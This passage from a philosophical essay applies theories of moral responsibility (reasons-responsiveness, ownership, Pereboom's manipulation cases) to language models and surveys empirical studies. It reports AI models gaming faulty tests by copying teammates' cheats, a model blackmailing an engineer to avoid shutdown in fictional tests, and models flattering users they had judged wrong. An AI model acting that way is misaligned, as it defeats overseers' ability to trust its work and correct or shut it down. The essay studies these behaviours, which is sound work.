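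So an agent that fails the fifth test may still be responding to a moral reason, as the debt agent is. It would be worse if the agent said it cared about not deceiving Daniel but sent the letter whenever no regulator could find out. It would then be like the man who rescues the child for a reward. The debt agent's mistake still matters in practice, because a firm that believed its explanation would expect it to send these letters in any country that permits them.

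## What models do when given moral arguments and corrections

Researchers have put real language models through tests similar to the imaginary debt agent's. An early study, Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), drew on Fischer and Ravizza to look for "reason-responsiveness" in four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to decide whether a self-driving car should hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four chose the cliff, but when Porter told them that the passenger was their mother, all four chose to hit the pedestrians. Porter then added pedestrians until each model switched back to the cliff, and introduced friends who pleaded with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to sacrifice its mother to save 20 pedestrians before the friends pleaded, but only to save 500 afterwards. When Porter asked the models to look for inconsistencies in their decisions,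 all four found some.

Porter took these changes as evidence that the models respond to reasons, and would have given up that hypothesis if their decisions had stayed the same. But a program that picked a new answer at random whenever the prompt changed would also have passed this test. Unlike the debt agent's testers, Porter did not compare the effects of important and unimportant changes. The pleading friends come closest to an unimportant change, and they swayed all four models. Porter counted this as responsiveness, and did the same when the models concluded on review that the friends should not have swayed them.

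Porter also asked the models to score each option from −100 to +100, and some of their ratings are hard to understand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave −80 to killing the two pedestrians when the passenger was a stranger, and +20 when the passenger was its mother. Many people would save their mother, but few would call the result good. Porter acknowledged that the study used few dilemmas and models. Later researchers have used many more of both, and most have included the sort of comparison that Porter left out.

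### Good arguments and mere pushback

A model that responds to good arguments must be able to tell them from bad ones. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this on two sizes of Google's Gemma-4 model, using 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated for quality. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the smaller model agreed with them 93% of the time and the larger one 95%, excluding pairs on which a model gave no stable preference. Even on the clearest pairs, the smaller model switched sides 23% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two arguments, compared with less than 3% for the larger model. So a sufficiently large model can usually recognise a good argument, or at least one that people think is good.

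*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) examines whether good arguments change a model's own view. The researchers gave eight models, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers measured the probability of each answer, so they could detect a shift in a model's view even if its most likely answer stayed the same.

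Wang and Koch then gave each model an argument for an answer on the other side of the scale, at varying distances from the model's own answer. When the recommended answer was two points away, most of the probability that the newer models took from their old answer went to the recommended one. When it was four or more points away, hardly any did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended answer in 157 trials at those distances. To check whether the arguments for distant answers were simply worse, Wang and Koch had a model rate every argument for persuasiveness and clarity without knowing the distance. Controlling for these ratings and a few other features of the text changed the effect of distance by at most 19%.

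Reasonable people disagree about these dilemmas, so it is a weak defence of the models to say that sensible people also distrust clever arguments for conclusions they find monstrous. A model that responds only to views close to its own will also be hardest to correct when it is most badly wrong. The study doesn't show, however, that the quality of an argument makes no difference. Wang and Koch allowed for quality when they measured the effect of distance, but they did not compare strong and weak arguments for the same answer.

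In their next study, they offered no argument. They picked an answer that the model had not favoured and told it that this was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer 91% of the time when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models switched much less often. GPT-5.4 came to prefer the planted answer only 12% of the time when told it was its own.

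Finally, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself that were told to argue for particular answers. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two weakest models in this study, lost confidence in their original answer with each additional opponent. The others held firm against two opponents and one supporter. Some of them gave way when all three copies opposed them, but much less often than the weak models.

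*SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral scenarios and other questions, and found that the models changed their answers when the user's wording merely took a view for granted, without adding any fact or argument. An instruction not to be sycophantic sometimes made this worse. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often a model that had cleared someone of wrongdoing reversed its verdict under pressure from the user. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so 33% of the time, and between 14% and 66% of the time depending on which remedy the researchers tried.

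These results make it harder to argue that models are regularly receptive, because a model that gives up a moral view after an objection may not have been moved by the objection's merits. They don't refute the claim, though, because people also resist views far from their own, stick to positions they think they have taken, and give in to unanimous groups. Wang and Koch designed their studies around these well-known findings. If such habits ruled out regular receptivity, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognizing reasons that an outsider can understand, and they allow for mistakes. GPT-5.4's occasional lapses are compatible with such a pattern, but GPT-4o's readiness to adopt whatever position it is told it took earlier is hard to fit into one.

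### Rewording and reordering

On a popular Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 of these posts and had four models decide whether the narrator was at fault, or the other person, or everyone, or no one, or whether they couldn't tell. They then altered the story, or the way they asked the question, and counted how often the verdict changed:

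| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they just asked again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| A short remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| The point of view from which the story is told | 24.3% |
| The order of the answer (explanation before verdict) | 22.8% |
| The place in the prompt where the instructions appear | 22.5% |
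| The instructions themselves (the model sees only the story) | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, which counts in the models' favour. The short remarks are harder to interpret, since some add evidence. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious, and asked whether he was wrong. When the researchers replaced this question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The facts had not changed, but a man who is sure of his innocence may be less considerate than one who asks. Across all the posts, such self-justification increased blame slightly, so the models were not simply agreeing with the narrator.

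Changing a verdict because the instructions appear in a different place is much harder to defend, since their position doesn't make anyone's conduct better or worse. The 55% figure for removing the instructions altogether is less reliable, because the models then gave free-form advice and another model had to convert it into a verdict. Two people who tried to do this by hand agreed only about two thirds of the time. But the direction of the change is clear, since models blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when the researchers asked for a verdict and in 9% when they did not.

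The theory gives one reason not to treat all of these changes as failures. Receptivity is the ability to see *sufficient* reasons. If the considerations on both sides of a quarrel are nearly equal, there may be no sufficient reason to see, and wavering is not a mistake. When the researchers edited the stories, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, while verdicts against the other person changed only 9% of the time. But verdicts against the narrator changed 30% of the time, and it is unlikely that so many of those cases were evenly balanced.

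Second, we have to hold fixed the process that produced the act. Moving a model's instructions from the top of the prompt to lower down might create a different process with its own regular pattern. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that giving GPT-4o a persona made it blame narrators more, but giving one to Llama 4 Maverick or Qwen3-235B made them blame narrators less. This may be a reason to test each persona separately. But if we count every change of layout as a new process, models will look consistent only because we never compare their answers across layouts. A persona can plausibly change how a model weighs reasons, but the position of an instruction should not, so it seems fairer to treat a change in answers caused by moving the instructions as a failure of receptivity.

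We can train a model to pass some of these tests without improving its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that each one forced a choice between two duties. The small Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners. After training, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But when the researchers presented the same quarrel from each side, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44% of the time, almost as often as before. It also accepted users' framing of their problems more often and identified the moral of a fable correctly less often.

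The model had largely learned a style. Its answers used more words such as "must" and fewer such as "because", a pattern the model had favoured when acting as judge. Without the training, the same model reversed its verdicts even less often, 2.1% of the time, when the researchers showed it four well-chosen examples, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, up from 5%. So consistency under reordering is necessary for regular receptivity but is weak evidence of it.

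### Stated reasons and the reasons that count

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that testers should judge a model's reasoning as well as its answers. They reviewed 69 studies of models' moral competence published from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and three quarters compared them with some standard of correctness, even though reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. Fewer than half asked models to justify their verdicts. Only one required models to pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information, and only three tested whether models can identify when to ask for more information.

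This is good advice, since two models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. However, a model's reasoning tells us about its decision only if it helped to produce that decision. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups of people. Each model reasoned before deciding in half of the tests and gave its reasons after deciding in the other half. Another model sorted the reasons into those that appeal to outcomes, such as saving more lives, and those that appeal to duties or rights, such as treating everyone equally.

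Whether models reasoned before or after deciding affected both their decisions and their reasons. Models that reasoned first chose the larger group more often, averaging 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always choosing it. Models that decided first averaged 0.64, yet they appealed to outcomes more. These findings don't strictly conflict, because saving a doctor for the good she will do is also an appeal to outcomes. But they suggest that explanations given after deciding often did not describe what had led to the choice. Reasons given before deciding also correlated more strongly with the choice than reasons given afterwards.

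The study supports the claim that a model's reasoning can be part of the process that produces its decision. It is weaker evidence that any particular stated reason was the one that mattered. The correlations compare whole models, and Samway and colleagues say that these correlations can't establish causes. To establish a cause, researchers would have to remove a reason the model cites and see whether its decision changes, as in the debt agent's case, where we changed the law and then the facts.

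Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee steadier judgements either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering. These changed their verdicts 19% of the time when the researchers changed how they asked, only slightly less often than the ordinary models. The more often models stopped to check their conclusions on a given case, the less they agreed about it. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since hard cases would lead to both, but it didn't resolve the disagreement.

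Training may be able to connect a model's explanations to its conduct more closely. *Self-CTRL* (2026) either trains a model's explanations to fit its behaviour, so that it describes more accurately when it refuses requests, or trains its behaviour to fit its stated principles. The difference matters for responsibility because only the second method changes which reasons the model acts on. The first makes the model's explanations more accurate, but the process they describe may be as bad as before.

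*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that such reports can follow a model's behaviour as it changes. The researchers trained a model to explain its answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They also taught it to answer nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, but did not train it to explain those answers. Its explanations were still accurate for 90% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 80% of those it had never seen. This is encouraging for using a model's own account to learn why it did something, but answering nonsense questions is very different from deciding whether to deceive someone.

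Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity clause requires that, in some scenario, the agent act *for* the reason it recognises. These studies suggest that models can meet this requirement, since reasoning before they choose affects what they choose. They also show that asking a model to explain its choice afterwards can't establish that it met the requirement.

### Whether conduct follows, and whether correction lasts

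*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of a person's conduct with what the models told that person. Models that had judged the conduct wrong often left this out of their reply, and either endorsed the user's view or took no position. Tact might explain some of this, but not the cases in which models told users they were right after concluding that the users' conduct was wrong. These models recognised a reason and did not act on it.

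Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran a much larger set of experiments on conduct, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code contained a mistake, so every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

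In most of the experiments, agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 96% |
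| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected (in all but one case) | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and an honest teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

The figures come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, though, rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. When agents were told that a teammate had been penalized for cheating, two thirds still copied the cheat.

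Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. The first is that an accepted cheat may look like permission. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and the identical cheat spread much less when the record did not show it as accepted. Similarly, an employee who sees her manager keep approving a forbidden shortcut may conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously. On this explanation, the agents were responding to a reason, though a bad one, because the approval came from an automatic check that could not tell a cheat from a solution. But permission can't explain why agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. The second explanation is that the record showed them how to cheat, giving them code that worked when every honest solution failed.

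In either case, the agents had a sufficient reason not to cheat, and most of them acted on it when they were alone. So they could recognise the actual reason against what they did, as Todd and Tognazzini's clause requires. They were also reactive, and to much weaker reasons than the house fire it would take to get Fred outside. In one experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. An agent that cheats in this situation is less like Fred than like someone who knows the rules and breaks them because everyone else does, and we don't normally excuse that person.

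However, the reason Vaid tested was mainly an instruction. Vaid did not ask whether the agents thought cheating was wrong, or whether they would have cheated if the faulty code could have hurt someone. So we can learn a lot from the experiments about the agents' reactivity, but little about whether they recognise moral reasons. The experiments also involve only programming tasks, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

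The results do not hold for every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this may not be a general difference between the companies. But Opus 5.5's results show that a language model can follow a rule while its teammates benefit from breaking it, so the other models' failures are not inevitable.

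Corrections during use can fail in a different way, because the earlier mistake stays in the conversation. Wang and Koch persuaded eight models to adopt a planted answer, then gave each model an argument for the answer it had originally preferred. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of the planted answers, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, kept 86%. It made no difference whether the model had first taken the answer to be its own or someone else's.

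A bad example also influences an agent for about as long as the text containing it stays in the agent's context. When Vaid's agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. We should expect good influences, such as the employee's objection to the debt agent's letter, to fade in the same way. This short duration does not undermine control, because Fischer and Ravizza's clauses concern the process that produced an act, and people with severe memory loss can respond to reasons too. But to make a correction last, the developer usually has to retrain the model.

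### Teaching the reasons or only the behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, compared training a model on examples of good conduct alone with training it on examples that also explain why the conduct is good. The study used fictional scenarios in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence in his emails that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of tests, on average.

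The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also behaved well but more often discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%.

The more surprising result came from conversations that looked nothing like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations improved the model's behaviour as much as the best of the other datasets, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model never had to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character and values it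 wants Claude to have), the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, while training on scenarios like the tests mostly improved results on those tests. We would expect this difference between an agent that has learned why something is wrong and one that has learned what to do in a familiar situation. If Eleanor's friend had explained what is wrong with eating meat, Eleanor would probably have seen that the reason applies to chickens too.

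Another possibility, which Kutasov and colleagues suggest, is that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, though the name is morally irrelevant. In one experiment, training on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few of which involved anything like blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Similar gains survived later rounds of training. So the explanations may work partly by giving the model a clearer idea of the character it is supposed to play, as well as by teaching it which facts count against an act.

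The two explanations are compatible, because people also learn reasons partly by learning what a decent person would do. To separate them, researchers could compare sound explanations with equally long and earnest ones that give bad reasons for the same conduct. If the bad ones worked equally well, the effect would not come from the content of the reasons. In the study, Anthropic tested its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, on three kinds of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and they don't claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking.

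Other studies suggest that putting reasons into training is not enough on its own. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded their model for arguments that it judged to be good, and it became more decisive without judging better. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, used a standard outside the argument. Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution, and the researchers discarded examples of bad conduct. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, reported preliminary evidence that training text describing a model's tendency to cheat, without showing any cheating, could increase or decrease its cheating. A model may therefore come to behave as its training text describes, even if the text gives it no reason to.

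*MoralReason* (2025) trained a model on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, rewarding it both for its decisions and for reasoning in the manner of a particular moral theory. The model then applied the theory to scenarios it had not seen. This worked both for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, and for theories based on duty, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But because the same method can teach rival theories, success at reasoning within one of them does not show that the model can tell which considerations are sufficient when the theories disagree.

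Together with the advice experiment, this supports the receptivity clause more than any of the results from models in use. With the right training, a model can apply a moral consideration well beyond the cases in which it learned it, in its conduct as well as in what it says. This doesn't show that the model was persuaded during training, because training adjusts its weights until it produces the desired kind of text and gives it no opportunity to consider the explanation and reject it. Pettit distinguishes offering people reasons from conditioning them, and this training is conditioning, even though it uses reasons as its material. The resulting process can still respond to reasons, but whether its values count as the model's own depends on the ownership condition.

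## Ownership: agents whose values were installed by others

Training may produce a model that responds well to moral reasons. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the model would still lack guidance control unless the process that responds were its own. They added this requirement with human cases in mind, such as a neurosurgeon secretly replacing someone's way of reasoning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent comes to own a process by *taking responsibility* for it, which has three parts:

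1. The agent sees itself as the source of its acts, whose choices make a difference to the world.
2. It accepts that it is a fair target of praise, blame and similar reactions.
3. It reaches these beliefs in an appropriate way, on the basis of evidence and not through brainwashing or trickery.

Suppose a girl throws a ball indoors and sees that her throw has smashed her brother's model ship. Her brother is angry and her parents make her apologise, and after many such episodes she comes to accept that these reactions are fair. She doesn't have to repeat this for every act, because she has taken responsibility for what comes from her ordinary thinking, including her decision to cheat in an exam ten years later. If a hypnotist makes her cheat, the act comes from a kind of process for which she has never taken responsibility.

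Ownership therefore depends on the agent's past, just as two burns can look and feel exactly alike but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn. Frankfurt disagrees, and thinks responsibility depends only on how a person's mind is organised when they act, however it came to be that way.

Critics object that someone could escape responsibility by failing to see himself in the right way. A man who always insists that other people make him lose his temper seems more to blame for his outbursts. But this man probably takes credit when he keeps his temper, and he expects other people to answer for theirs. So he has accepted that he is generally a fair target of praise and blame, and he can't withdraw that acceptance whenever it becomes inconvenient. The objection is stronger in the case of someone who has never accepted this.

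### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, who thinks that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, tries to show that a history of manipulation differs in no important way from an ordinary one. In each of his cases, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists can stimulate Plum's brain by remote control. They press a button just before he considers what to do, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
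2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would one day kill White.
3. Plum grew up in a community that indoctrinated him with the same egoism.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum. He grew up normally in a deterministic world and came to reason in the same way.

In all of these cases, Plum's reasoning responds to reasons and he does not act on an irresistible desire. Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in Case 1. If so, he can't be responsible in Case 2 either, because it can't matter whether the scientists intervened a few seconds or forty years before the killing. Nor can he be responsible in Case 3, because indoctrination in childhood is not relevantly different from programming at birth. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in these three cases is that causes beyond his control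 determined what he did. That is also true in Case 4.

The ownership condition seems to block this argument at the start, because Plum has never taken responsibility for reasoning that begins when somebody presses a button. Pereboom replies that the scientists could also make Plum see himself as the source of his acts and as a fair target of blame. If they did this by implanting the beliefs directly, he would fail the third part of the condition. In Case 2 they don't need to, because Plum grows up among people who praise and blame him, sees how his acts affect them, and reaches the same conclusion as the girl with the ball on the same kind of evidence. He meets all three parts, so the theory implies that he is responsible for killing White.

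### Accepting the verdict or requiring a history

Defenders of the theory can accept that a manipulated agent is responsible, or they can say that responsibility requires a history the manipulated agent lacks. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, call these the hard-line and soft-line replies, and note that the same philosopher can give different replies to different cases.

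The hard line is difficult to accept in Mele's case of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, a murderer who enjoys killing. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits all her values, and she kills him that afternoon. Frankfurt's view implies that she is as responsible as Chuck, who worked for years to make himself wholehearted about cruelty.

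Perhaps we excuse Sally only because the psychologists are so obviously to blame that we overlook her share. We can check this with a case that doesn't involve them. Natalie is just like Sally, except that a freak electromagnetic storm changed her values. Nobody else is to blame for the killing, but Natalie still seems to be a victim.

McKenna offers a better defence of the hard line by reversing Pereboom's argument, so that it runs from Case 4 to Case 1. Someone undecided about determinism should have no firm view on whether Plum is responsible in Case 4. If none of the cases differs relevantly from the next, they should have no firm view about Case 1 either. McKenna adds that real people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report, and we still hold them responsible. This shows that Pereboom needs more than the similarity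 between the cases. But the verdict on Case 1 seems much clearer than any verdict on Case 4, so we can reasonably give it more weight.

On the soft line, Mele suggests that an agent is not autonomous if someone has given it values that it can't shed, in a way that bypassed its capacity to assess them. Sally is a clear example, because she had values of her own and would have rejected Chuck's if anyone had asked her. Plum in Case 2 is not, because he had no capacity to assess anything when the scientists programmed him. Fischer's recent position is similar. Gudmunsen reports that he thinks Plum is not responsible in Case 1, because the process that leads him to kill is not his own, but is responsible in Case 2. In 2006, Fischer had called Plum responsible but not blameworthy in the first three cases, the same verdict he and Ravizza had given on Fred's staying at home.

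On Fischer's recent position, Case 1 differs from Case 2 because the scientists in Case 1 overrode the reasoning of an existing man who would have spared White, while in Case 2 they overrode nobody. This explanation doesn't rely on the length of time between the programming and the killing. But it requires us to hold Plum responsible in Case 2 for doing exactly what someone programmed him to do, which many people find hard to believe. We can make this easier to accept by saying that he is less to blame. De Marco and Cyr report a suggestion that manipulation makes it harder for Plum to do the right thing, since he would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations. The same consideration excused Fred, and it doesn't depend on Plum's history.

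There is also reason to doubt that determinism explains our verdict on any of these cases. In a case that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele, manipulators change a woman named Paru as they changed Sally, but her world is not deterministic. Nothing settles in advance whether she will kill one neighbour, kill the other, or fall unconscious. She kills one of them. If Paru is not responsible either, the manipulation seems to be what excuses her.

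### A firm that somebody else has changed

*Do group agents have free will?* reports Haji's 2006 argument that groups face an "uphill battle" if they have to be the ultimate originators of their acts. People create a company, choose its aims and design its decision procedures. Hakli and Mäkelä raise a similar worry in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, arguing that the purpose for which members create a group becomes the core of its values, so even its critical reflection on what to do starts from a perspective that the members gave it. The worry remains even when a board commits its firm to a safety device that no director supports, because the members set the firm up to depart from their opinions in such cases.

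In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess replies that a company acts from its own "actional springs", Haji's phrase for what moves an agent to act, and from its own reasons-responsive mechanism. Her account of how commitments form strengthens this reply. If many of Acme's commitments arise from its culture, or from departments that never meet, then nobody designed them, so they can't all be instruments of somebody's purpose.

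Hess also explains when a commitment is not a company's own. She says that a belief imposed on a company in violation of its existing commitments would be external to it, and compares this to brainwashing or hypnosis. Suppose that the day after buying Acme, an investor bypasses its committees and orders the night shift to pour solvent into the river, and the workers obey because they are afraid of losing their jobs. Acme would still be legally responsible, but if the comparison holds, the investor and the workers are morally responsible and Acme is not. Hess thinks such cases are extremely unusual. New chief executives do change companies, but gradually, and only after much negotiation with the commitments and structures already in place.

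This makes Acme like Sally, and the comparison is useful because we can check whether a change went through the company's own decision-making process. If the investor had argued for cheaper disposal in Acme's committee, and the committee had weighed the harm to the fish against the savings and agreed, the dumping would have been Acme's own act. However, the comparison doesn't help with a company's first aims, because the founders chose them before there was a company to override, and in that respect every company is like Plum in Case 2.

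Like companies, people don't choose the values they start with. If an ultimate originator is an agent whose motives don't come from anything outside it, Haji's requirement would excuse human beings as well as companies. Elsewhere, Haji asks less of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires that a person's values be *authentic*, meaning she acquired them in a way that let her assess them and decline to act on them. A child whose parents beat her into being sweet doesn't have authentic values. Acme can meet a version of this standard if its board reviews the founders' aims and its staff can argue against them, but a shell company whose directors sign whatever the owner sends them can't.

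Historical conditions like these usually concern how an agent *acquired* its attitudes. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, argues that they need revising because a manipulator can also remove attitudes. The investor could close Acme's environmental department, delete its policy on rivers and change nothing else. Acme would then pollute the river because of its commitment to profit, which it acquired in a normal way. This seems no more Acme's own doing than the dumping on Tuesday. So we should also ask what an outsider removed from a company, not only what the outsider added.

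### Is training more like upbringing or implanting?

Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's character is much like manipulating a person. They observe that most arguments against robot responsibility name some capacity that robots lack, which engineers then promise to add. So they suppose a robot has every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and critical reflection. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities and its values. They compare the robot to another of Mele's victims, Beth, a philosopher with many interests whose dean has her brainwashed into loving twelve-hour working days.

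One objection is that people also owe their characters to things they didn't choose, such as their genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. In their example, a soldier's son absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but grows uneasy after years of killing and ends up a peace activist. He could shed the values his father gave him. They say a robot can learn too, but it needs some objective first, such as a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training. They treat this function as a value that the robot can't shed.

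That may be true of some robots, but it doesn't describe a language model very well. Developers use rewards to adjust the model's weights, and normally no reward function is running when somebody later asks the model to write a letter. The reward is more like a parent's approval, which shapes what a child comes to value but is not itself one of the child's values. People also have basic drives they can't shed, such as aversion to pain, and this doesn't stop them from being responsible.

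We can make the comparison more precise by asking what makes upbringing different from what the psychologists did to Sally:

| | Upbringing | Implanting values in an adult | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there settled values to override? | Not at first | Yes | Hardly any at first, but more as training goes on |
| Can the learner question a lesson and reject it? | Increasingly | No | No, even if it could state an objection |
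| Does the learner's own conduct affect what comes next? | Yes | No | Sometimes, when developers score the model's own answers |
| Can the learner revise the result later? | Yes, though often slowly | Perhaps | Within a conversation or through its memory, but not in its weights |

A model trained only to predict text can continue a saint's diary or a murderer's equally well. It has no settled character, so the training that first gives it one overrides very little and is more like Case 2 than Case 1. Retraining a model with stable values to hold the opposite ones is closer to what happened to Sally. Both kinds of training differ from upbringing, because a teenager can refuse to absorb a rule she thinks is unfair and a model in training can't.

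Gudmunsen offers a different reason for excusing designed agents: an agent is not responsible for an act if *another agent's* action was its causal source, meaning the cause on which it most reliably depended. If you decide to go home and then go, the causal source is normally your decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. But if a kidnapper had been determined to take you home whatever you chose, your decision would not have been the causal source. Parents influence their children but are rarely the causal source of most of what they do, whereas designers usually are the causal source of what their systems do. Gudmunsen concluded in 2023 that every existing artificial system, including those produced by standard machine learning, fails this condition. Gudmunsen's preferred solution was to let artificial agents evolve, so that their actions would depend more on natural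 forces than on anyone's choices.

This account handles Case 2 well, since the neuroscientists are the causal source of what Plum does. But it implies that Natalie is responsible for killing her neighbour, because a storm is not an agent. Gudmunsen accepts this result in a similar case, where an electrical field changes Beth. It is hard to see why Sally should be innocent and Natalie guilty when the same thing happened to both their minds.

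The account also has the odd implication that a language model its developers couldn't control would be a better candidate for responsibility than one they had trained successfully. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated although their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests although its developers didn't want it to. Gudmunsen thinks that even an accidental manipulator undermines responsibility, so the developers' intentions don't matter here. But the less reliably a model's conduct depends on what its developers do, the less plausible it is that they are the causal source of that conduct. The implication may be right about blame, but it would be strange to say that a model's honesty is less its own because the training worked.

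Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also treats design as a form of covert manipulation, and concludes that it excuses machines but not companies, because a company chooses through its human members. This fits the case of Acme, whose staff can come to object to the aims its founders chose. Hakli and Mäkelä instead think that a group's permanent dependence on its members counts against its responsibility, while a robot at least acts without continuous human control. Courtenage's conclusion seems better, since the members who revise a company's aims are part of the company. Courtenage also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom. This exception may matter more for language models than for traditional robots, because training a model to be honest leaves it much more to work out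 than training it to recite a list of forbidden sentences.

Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories, though some theories make them much harder to design than others. That seems correct for Fischer and Ravizza's theory. If Plum can own his reasoning in Case 2, being designed doesn't by itself prevent an AI system from owning its reasoning. The system still has to take responsibility, and Plum did so over many years of living with other people.

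Some kinds of blame may not depend on ownership. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare two taxi drivers, a man called Travis and a self-driving car called Tesber. Each cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Calling Travis ruthless would still be accurate if evil neuroscientists had made him that way, though his history might make it unfair to punish him. Altehenger and colleagues say the same of Tesber, whose programmers gave it its goal.

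They defend only what Shoemaker calls attributability, the kind of responsibility that makes disdain fitting, and they allow that a manipulated agent may not deserve harmful blame. Within those limits, they seem to be right about history. But because they defend only attributability, their argument can't show that Tesber has guidance control. If profit is the only thing that counts for Tesber, it is like the heater company with its recall formula, and it fails the requirement to recognise moral reasons, whoever installed its goal.

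### A model that says "I take responsibility"

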